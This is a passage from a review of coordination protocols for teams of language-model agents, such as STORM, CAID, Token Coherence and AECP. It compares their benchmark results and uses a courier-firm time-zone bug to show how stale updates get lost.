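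Whether interrupting a skill is worthwhile also depends on how much of it remains. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent is duplicating its partner's work, and that stopping wastes the equivalent of 5 steps. With 20 steps left, interrupting saves 16 steps on average, which is more than the 5 wasted. With only 5 steps left, it saves 4 on average, so it isn't worth it. Tambe's rule for sending messages makes the same kind of comparison, but BayesBeliefAgent uses the same conditions for interrupting a skill whether it has just begun or is nearly finished.

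Its thresholds may also suit some kitchens better than others. Goel and colleagues varied four settings, one at a time, in the Open layout with logistics partners, and their chosen values gave the highest reward each time. The most striking comparison of replanning effort comes from the same layout and partners, so it may somewhat overstate the method's advantage.

### Where better timing is not enough

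The method hardly helped in Forced Coordination, a layout where the cooks depend closely on each other. The gap fell only from 0.47 to 0.42, and BayesBeliefAgent's average rewards ranged from 0 to 45, depending on the partners and the language model. Goel and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's planning. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised the reward in three of the six Open and Ring settings and lowered it in the other three.

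BayesBeliefAgent did better than ProAgent in most settings. Using GPT-4o with logistics partners in the Open layout, BayesBeliefAgent earned 1,533 and ProAgent 732. But with cooking partners in that layout, ProAgent earned 388 and BayesBeliefAgent 337. Goel and colleagues also tested two reinforcement-learning agents, GAMMA and TALENTS, which had learned the game by practising with many different partners. The better of the two beat every language-model agent in seven of nine settings, though once by only 398 to 395. In the Ring layout, TALENTS earned between 935 and 1,237, and BayesBeliefAgent between 231 and 705.

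By contrast, Agashe and colleagues had earlier found that pairs of GPT-4-turbo agents beat pairs of trained agents in three of five layouts of the onion-soup version. The recipe was simpler, and the trained agents had learned to play with copies of themselves or a small population of similar agents. GPT-4-turbo and the other models did worse on questions about a partner's intentions and on planning together than on questions about the kitchen. Overcooked is therefore a fairly easy test, since an agent can often find something useful to do by looking at the pots and counters.

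Most of the evidence for BayesBeliefAgent also comes from tests with trained partners that had fixed preferences. These partners changed jobs but never their overall strategy. When two language-model agents worked together in the Open layout, BayesBeliefAgent pairs averaged 720 and ProAgent pairs 561. The standard deviation for the ProAgent pairs was 675, so this difference is weak evidence that BayesBeliefAgent performs better.

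Coding agents would need a different way to detect contradictions. The kitchen has a short list of skills, written by hand, and software that can estimate how likely each move is under each skill. The courier firm has no such list for A. If B's plan includes "A will convert the callers", A's message at 10:15 directly contradicts it, but a change that A never announces would be harder to detect. B would have to judge from A's edits whether A was still converting the callers, had finished or had moved on to something else.

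## Protocols that make agents see and respond to changes

B may never work out from A's edits that A has moved on. But the harness carries out the reads and edits that agents make with its tools, so it can record which version of a file B has read and detect when A changes that file. Several recent designs use such records to have the harness detect changes instead of relying on the model. Depending on the design, the harness steps in when an agent saves its work, merges it, reads a file or reports that it has finished.

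### Three ways to combine parallel edits

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, describe STORM, which steps in when an agent saves. A manager agent divides a programming job among "engineer" agents, which all work in the same copy of the project. Each file has a version number that rises by one with every edit, and STORM records which version of each file an agent has read. It accepts an agent's edit only if, for every file g that the agent has read,

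version read(g) = current version(g).

Suppose B read version 7 of the date function's file at 10:00, and A's edit at 10:05 created version 8. When B tries to save its collection rule at 10:20, STORM rejects the edit, even though nobody else has changed the file B is editing. The rejection lists the files that have changed since B read them. Unlike an alert, which B could ignore, the rejection forces B to read the date function again, because its next attempt would otherwise fail the same check.

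STORM thus guarantees that no accepted edit is based on an old version of a file the agent has read, but a later edit can still break an earlier one. If B had saved its rule at 10:04, one minute before A's change, STORM would have accepted both edits and the customer would have gotten the same bug. B's copy would have been current when B saved, and A would have had no reason to read B's rule before changing the function.

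*CoAgent* (2026) describes a similar case with two agents that manage online services. One is repairing services that run a faulty version of a program. The other creates a trial copy of one of these services, including the faulty version. Two seconds later, the first agent repairs the services on its list, but the list dates from before the copy existed, so the copy keeps the faulty version. This happens even though the agents never changed the same object.

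CAID, described in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026), gives each engineer agent its own copy of the project, called a worktree. The engineer edits its copy, runs the relevant tests and submits the result. The manager then merges the changes into the main version. If they conflict with another engineer's changes, the engineer that submitted them fetches the latest main version, resolves the conflict and submits again.

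This keeps agents from overwriting each other's unfinished work, but an agent also can't see its partner's changes while it works. B's tests would run against a date function that still returns Berlin time, and they would pass, as would A's. The two changes would merge without a conflict, and only a test of the merged program could reveal the bug.

*Aegis OS* (2026) proposes running such a check before a merged change reaches the shared project. In its example, one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name. The edits are on different lines, so they merge without a conflict, but the check fails and the harness cancels the change. A missing function is easy to detect because the program can't run without it. The Berlin bug would pass the same check unless someone had written a test such as "a booking at 15:30 must not get same-day collection".

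The third approach lets all agents edit at once and uses conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), data structures with rules for automatically combining simultaneous edits. Once every copy has received the same edits, all copies are identical, whatever order the edits arrived in. Sergey Pugachev's CodeCRDT (2025) applies this to coding agents. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe it as coordination through a shared state that agents can observe and that always converges to the same result.

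Convergence guarantees that A and B end up with the same text, but not that the text makes sense. A's new function and B's comparison with 14:00 would both remain, so every copy would contain the same bug.

### How the approaches compare in tests

Liu, Chen and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, which removes the working code from 16 Python libraries for agents to write again. They compared STORM with a single agent and with a team that used CAID's method. The table shows the average share of tests passed per library.

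| Model | One agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate worktrees with every model, but it beat the single agent only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When every test counts equally, which gives more weight to large libraries, STORM led with all three models. With Sonnet, it scored 46.2%, against 20.7% for the single agent.

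Comments may contribute more to STORM's success than its version check does. Its engineer agents write a one-line comment above each block they change, saying who changed it and what it is for. Without these comments, the Sonnet team's average fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, and its share of all tests passed fell from 46.2% to 26.6%, close to the 24.6% for separate worktrees. Unlike a version number, which shows only that something has changed, a comment can explain what a partner is trying to do. However, scores vary greatly between libraries and the comparison has no margins of error, so it is uncertain exactly how much comments and version checks each contribute.

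Liu, Chen and colleagues found that many of STORM's remaining failures came from edits that had passed the version check but didn't work together. The check can also miss edits that an agent makes from the command line. Because it tracks whole files, it sometimes rejects harmless edits, for example when two agents change unrelated functions in the same file.

Results for separate worktrees vary between studies. In Geng and Neubig's own tests, CAID beat a single agent with all three models on both benchmarks. The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 percentage points in their abstract are for MiniMax 2.5, the model that gained most. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gains were about 6 points on each benchmark. The newer models in the STORM experiment scored higher on their own, which may have left less for a team to add, but the studies also differ in other ways.

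CAID and STORM also differ in how team size affected their results. CAID's score on Commit0-Lite rose when the maximum number of engineers increased from two to four, then fell when it increased to eight. STORM's average rose from 71.3% with up to two engineers to 87.1% with up to eight, while the total cost rose from $199 to $429. This is some evidence that catching conflicts early makes larger teams workable, though each trend comes from one model and a small set of libraries.

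### Invalidation, from processors to agents

Engineers faced a similar problem with computer processors. Each core in a processor keeps copies of the data it uses most in its own small memory, called a cache. When one core changes a value, the copies in the other caches become stale. Sending every new value to every core would use a lot of capacity, much of it for values that no other core reads. Under the MESI protocol, which Papamarcos and Patel described in 1984, the core sends a short notice instead. The other cores mark their copies as invalid and fetch the new value only if they need it.

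Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, applies this to documents that agents share. MESI stands for the four states that a copy can be in:

- Modified: this agent has changed its copy, and the central copy is out of date.
- Exclusive: only this agent has a valid copy, which matches the central one.
- Shared: several agents may have valid copies.
- Invalid: the agent must fetch the document again before using it.

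At the courier firm, the date function would go through these states:

| Time | Event | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both agents have read the function | Shared | Shared |
| 10:04 | A asks for the sole right to edit it | Exclusive | Invalid |
| 10:05 | A changes it to return UTC | Modified | Invalid |
| 10:06 | A submits the new version | Shared | Invalid |
| 10:20 | B opens the function again | Shared | Shared |

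The last step happens only if B opens the function again. Invalidation prevents the harness from serving B an old copy, but the text B read at 10:00 is still in its context. Processors have the same limitation, because MESI doesn't change a value that a core has already loaded from its cache and is using. Concord addresses this part of the problem by replacing or removing the old text in the agent's context.

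Invalidation can save many tokens. Suppose four agents share a 5,000-token document that changes ten times. If the harness sends every new version to all of them, they receive

4 × 10 × 5,000 = 200,000 tokens.

If it sends only notices, and each agent rereads the document twice, they receive

4 × 2 × 5,000 = 40,000 tokens.

Notifying the other three agents of every change adds only 360 tokens, at the 12 tokens per notice that Parakhin assumes. The saving comes from document versions that no agent reads. If every agent reread the document after every change, the total would return to 200,000 tokens.

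Parakhin reports token savings of 84% to 95%, depending on how often the documents change. These figures come from a simulation in which agents chose documents at random and the program counted the tokens they would have received. The experiment didn't test whether real agents would reread at the right time or do better work.

The comparison also overstates the benefit of invalidation, because the baseline sends every document to every agent at every step, even when nothing has changed. In the scenario with the fewest changes, about six in the whole run, the baseline uses 1.98 million tokens and invalidation uses 98,000. A sensible alternative would give each agent the three documents once, then send each new version to the other three agents, using about 123,000 tokens. Compared with this alternative, invalidation saves about 20% instead of 95%. In the scenario with the most changes, it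 saves about 60% instead of 84%.

Language models can also take a long time to write, a problem processors don't have. To keep a crashed agent from blocking a document forever, the system cancels an agent's right to edit after 30 seconds by default. Parakhin found that on slow cloud servers this sometimes discarded a valid edit because the model hadn't finished writing it, so the other agents had no chance to see it.

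### When each copy is valid but the set is not

MESI keeps copies of a single item in agreement. Agents usually rely on several items, so the order in which they see changes also matters. Suppose A changes the date function to return UTC, then writes in the team's shared notes that every caller must now convert the result to Berlin time. If B sees the note before the new function, it adds the conversion and tests it against the old function. The test fails because B has added two hours to a result that was already in Berlin time. B may then remove the conversion, even though the new function requires it.

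A consistency model is a set of rules about when changes become visible and in what order. Processor designers have several precise ones, but *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody has formally defined one for memory shared by agents. According to the paper, such a model would need to specify when other agents can see changes, in what order they see them, and what an agent should do when it finds records that conflict or have expired. The last question is especially hard because agents rarely declare what depends on what. At the courier firm, for example, no record links the 14:00 deadline to the function's time zone.

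STORM and Parakhin offer partial answers. STORM's rule defines consistency for the files an agent has read, at the moment it writes. Parakhin proposes a limit on how far an agent's copy of one document may fall behind, and reports that a program for checking specifications found no violations. But the specification in his paper doesn't enforce the limit. It subtracts a version number from a count of steps, so an agent that reads a valid copy five times in a row exceeds the maximum of three. Neither proposal covers plans or promises, such as A's offer to fix the callers.

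The gap is part of a wider pattern. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on information that agents keep over time and found that research has focused more on storing and retrieving it than on controlling, correcting or removing it.

### How AECP delivers findings and tracks dependents

*AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most comprehensive of these designs. A leader divides a project into modules and assigns each to one worker, and the workers share a workspace. The protocol replaces all free-form messages between agents with structured records, which the harness processes according to fixed rules.

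A worker that discovers something useful records it as a finding:

a = ⟨c, s, e, z⟩.

Here c is the claim, s is the code it applies to, e is an optional test of the claim, and z indicates whether the claim has passed that test. One worker might record that getUserProfile returns nothing if the user doesn't exist. When another worker later opens that function, the harness returns the finding along with the code, so the worker doesn't have to remember or search for an earlier message. The harness also forwards new findings to workers whose modules are related.

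If a finding comes with a test, the harness runs the test before publishing the finding and rejects the finding if the test disproves it. If another worker later challenges the finding, the harness runs the test again. To keep the context short, the harness adds at most five findings of up to 280 characters each time a worker opens a file.

Interfaces between modules have a separate record, called a contract. If A and B built the courier firm's software this way, the rules would work as follows:

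1. A declares the date function's name, inputs and type of result. The harness creates a placeholder that B can import straight away, although calling it produces an error until A has written the real function.
2. B registers that its collection rule uses the function.
3. When A submits its code, the harness compares it with the contract without running it. It rejects the code if it finds a definite mismatch, such as a missing input. If it can't decide, it leaves the question to the workers' tests.
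4. If A revises the contract, the harness notifies B and marks it as stale. B can't finish its task while it has this mark.
5. B reads the revised contract and registers again, which removes the mark.

The comparison in step 3 addresses some of the broken promises seen in CooperBench, such as a promised parameter that was missing from the merged code. Steps 4 and 5 do more than an acknowledgement from B would, because they require B to read the change before it finishes its work.

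But B can read a revision without adapting to it. B could read that the function now returns UTC, register again and submit the same comparison with 14:00. The harness checks A's code against A's contract but doesn't check whether B uses the function correctly. Xue and colleagues say that adapting the dependent code remains the worker's responsibility. A stricter version could keep B marked as stale until a test of the connection between the modules passes, such as the test with the booking at 15:30, though someone would still have to write that test.

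The Berlin update might not trigger the rule. The function has the same name, takes the same inputs and still returns a date and a time, so A may see no need to revise the contract. If A recorded the time zone as a finding, the harness could deliver it to B but wouldn't stop B from finishing. Renaming the function from now_berlin to now_utc would let the harness detect the change in meaning, because A would have to revise the contract. Any code that still called the old name would also fail.

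The rule also depends on step 2. If B never registers that it uses the function, the harness won't mark B as stale.

### What AECP achieved

Xue and colleagues had teams with three workers build Python projects from written descriptions, using three benchmarks and five models. The free-form team had the same plan, tools and division of work as the AECP team, but its workers sent ordinary messages. The pass rates in the table are averages over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The middle two rates are calculated from the reported differences.

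| Method | Average test pass rate | AECP's relative gain | AECP's saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 47.1% | 10.6% | No average given |
| Team with free-form messages | about 41% | 28.2% | 16.5% |
| Separate worktrees, merged by a manager | about 48% | 8.5% | 24.9% |
| AECP | 52.1% | – | – |

AECP's largest gain is over a team that did worse than a single agent, as pairs also did in CooperBench. The comparison with a single agent is more useful for choosing a design. AECP scored 10.6%, or 5 percentage points, higher than one agent but used 46% more tokens. The difference was smaller with Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model. AECP scored 0.70 to the single agent's 0.71 on one benchmark, and 0.68 to 0.65 on another. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

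The free-form team's records suggest how many tokens poor coordination can waste. In 104 tasks, agents spent 26.8% of their tokens finding out things another agent already knew and 22.2% rewriting code because of incompatible decisions. A language model identified and classified these events. Xue and colleagues checked 50 of the flagged events by hand and agreed with the model on all of them, but that check doesn't show how many events the model missed.

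No experiment isolates the rule that marks dependents as stale. The closest one adds AECP's parts in two steps and counts tokens. With Opus 4.6 on one benchmark, moving from separate worktrees to a shared workspace with findings reduced the average from 12.31 million tokens per task to 9.17 million, and adding contracts reduced it to 7.96 million. The second step combines the placeholders, the checks on submitted code and the rule about stale dependents, and the paper gives no pass rates for the steps. With Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark, AECP used only about 3% fewer tokens than separate worktrees.

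The harness applied the rule in 62% of tasks, notifying dependent workers when a contract was revised. We don't know how many of them then changed their code, or how many would have noticed the revision anyway.

In the Opus 4.6 runs on one benchmark, the harness delivered 41.9 findings per task, and workers used 36% of them, according to a language model that read the logs. The unused findings aren't necessarily failures, since a finding can be correct but not useful for the task. Workers used about 45% of the findings that had passed a test and about 15% of the untested ones. The harness labels each finding as tested or untested, so agents may be discounting claims they can't verify. But testable findings may also be more specific and so easier to use. Showing agents the same findings with and without the label would separate the two explanations.

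### When to leave the work undivided

A team can avoid many missed updates by running its agents one after another, which *CoAgent* describes as the simplest way to prevent them from acting on outdated views. Each agent either inherits the full, updated context or starts with an empty one and reads the files again. Using a single agent for the whole job also removes the need to keep partners informed. That agent can still rely on an old copy of a file or continue with an old plan, but not because another agent failed to share an update.

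For small jobs, a single worker is often the better choice. Xue and colleagues let the leader decide how many workers to use for each of 104 tasks before any coding began. It chose one worker for 39 of them, including the 26 easiest. On those 39 tasks, the single worker passed 82% of the tests on average in 403 seconds, while a team of three took 749 seconds to pass the same share. Over all 104 tasks, choosing the team size reduced the average time from 786 to 639 seconds without changing the score.

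A team can do better than a single agent on larger jobs. In one run with Opus 4.6, a single agent did best on easy tasks and slightly better than AECP on medium ones, while AECP did best on hard ones. Giving a single agent more time may not help it catch up with a team. Geng and Neubig doubled a single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 and found little improvement, and some scores fell. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, single agents stopped on their own before reaching their limit in 97% of runs.

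A team of agents may still take longer and cost more than a single agent. On Commit0-Lite, CAID with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the score from 53.1% to 59.1%, but it took more than twice as long as a single agent and cost $8.10 instead of $1.90. The engineer agents worked in parallel, but merges and tests ran one at a time.

The benefit also depends on how the manager divides the work. Geng and Neubig compared two CAID runs on minitorch, a small machine-learning library. In one, the manager assigned an engineer to autodiff.py, a file that much of the library depends on, and the team passed 34.3% of the tests. In the other, nobody worked on that file, and the team passed 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent. Version checks or contracts would not have helped the second team, because its manager had overlooked the most important part of the job.

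Liu, Chen and colleagues report their highest scores, such as 87.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for running both STORM and a single agent and combining their results. According to their appendix, these scores count a test as passed if either program passes it. A user would have to choose one of the two programs, so 87.6% overstates what the combination would deliver. Running both also adds their costs together, which is why Geng and Neubig advise against waiting until a single agent fails on a long job before turning to a team.

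A manager can divide work among agents while keeping closely connected parts with one agent. CAID's manager gives the same engineer files that depend heavily on each other. In one STORM run, the manager assigned two connected files of the Jinja library to one engineer and scheduled dependent work around that assignment. The team completed this part without a rejected review, whereas a team with separate worktrees discovered the connection only when its changes conflicted at the merge.

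At the courier firm, changing the date function and writing a rule that uses it are both small jobs, and the second depends on the first, so one agent should do both. A team makes more sense if the firm also needs a new payment page and a driver app, which have little to do with the date function and would take one agent much longer.

### What each design repairs

An update can get lost when an agent works from a stale copy, doesn't track what its partner knows, fails to send or use a message, or keeps following an old plan. The table shows which of these failures each design addresses.

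| Design | Loss it addresses | Cost | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Partner's knowledge not tracked | A reply and the wait for it | Acting on what it has acknowledged |
| STEAM's rule for sending messages | No message | Messages that turn out to be unnecessary | Estimating what the partner already knows |
| CoBel-World's belief records | Partner's knowledge not tracked; no message | Extra text to update and predict beliefs | Recording beliefs correctly and acting on them |
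| Concord | Stale copy | 55% more tokens than when no file changes | Revising plans based on the old text |
| Current value on the confirmation page | Stale copy | A link from each page to the original record | Using the value shown |
| CUPMEM | Stale memory | Model calls whenever new information arrives | Applying the new situation without a cue |
| BayesBeliefAgent | Old plan | A handwritten list of skills and a way to predict moves | Choosing a better skill after the interruption |
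| STORM | Stale copy at the moment of saving | Rejected edits and repeated attempts | Fixing earlier work that a later change breaks |
| CAID | Stale copy at the moment of merging | 1.7 to 4.3 times the cost of one agent | Finding clashes that the tests don't cover |
| CodeCRDT | Stale copy of the shared text, but not of text already in context | Software that tracks and combines every edit | Noticing that combined edits contradict each other |
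| Token Coherence | Stale copy at the next read | A central record of all copies and a notice for each change | Deciding to read again |
| AECP | Stale copy; partner's knowledge not tracked; no message; partly, message not used | 46% more tokens than one agent | Registering what it relies on and adapting its code |
| One agent for the whole job | Partner's knowledge not tracked; no message; message not used | No parallel work | Refreshing its own copies and revising its own plan |
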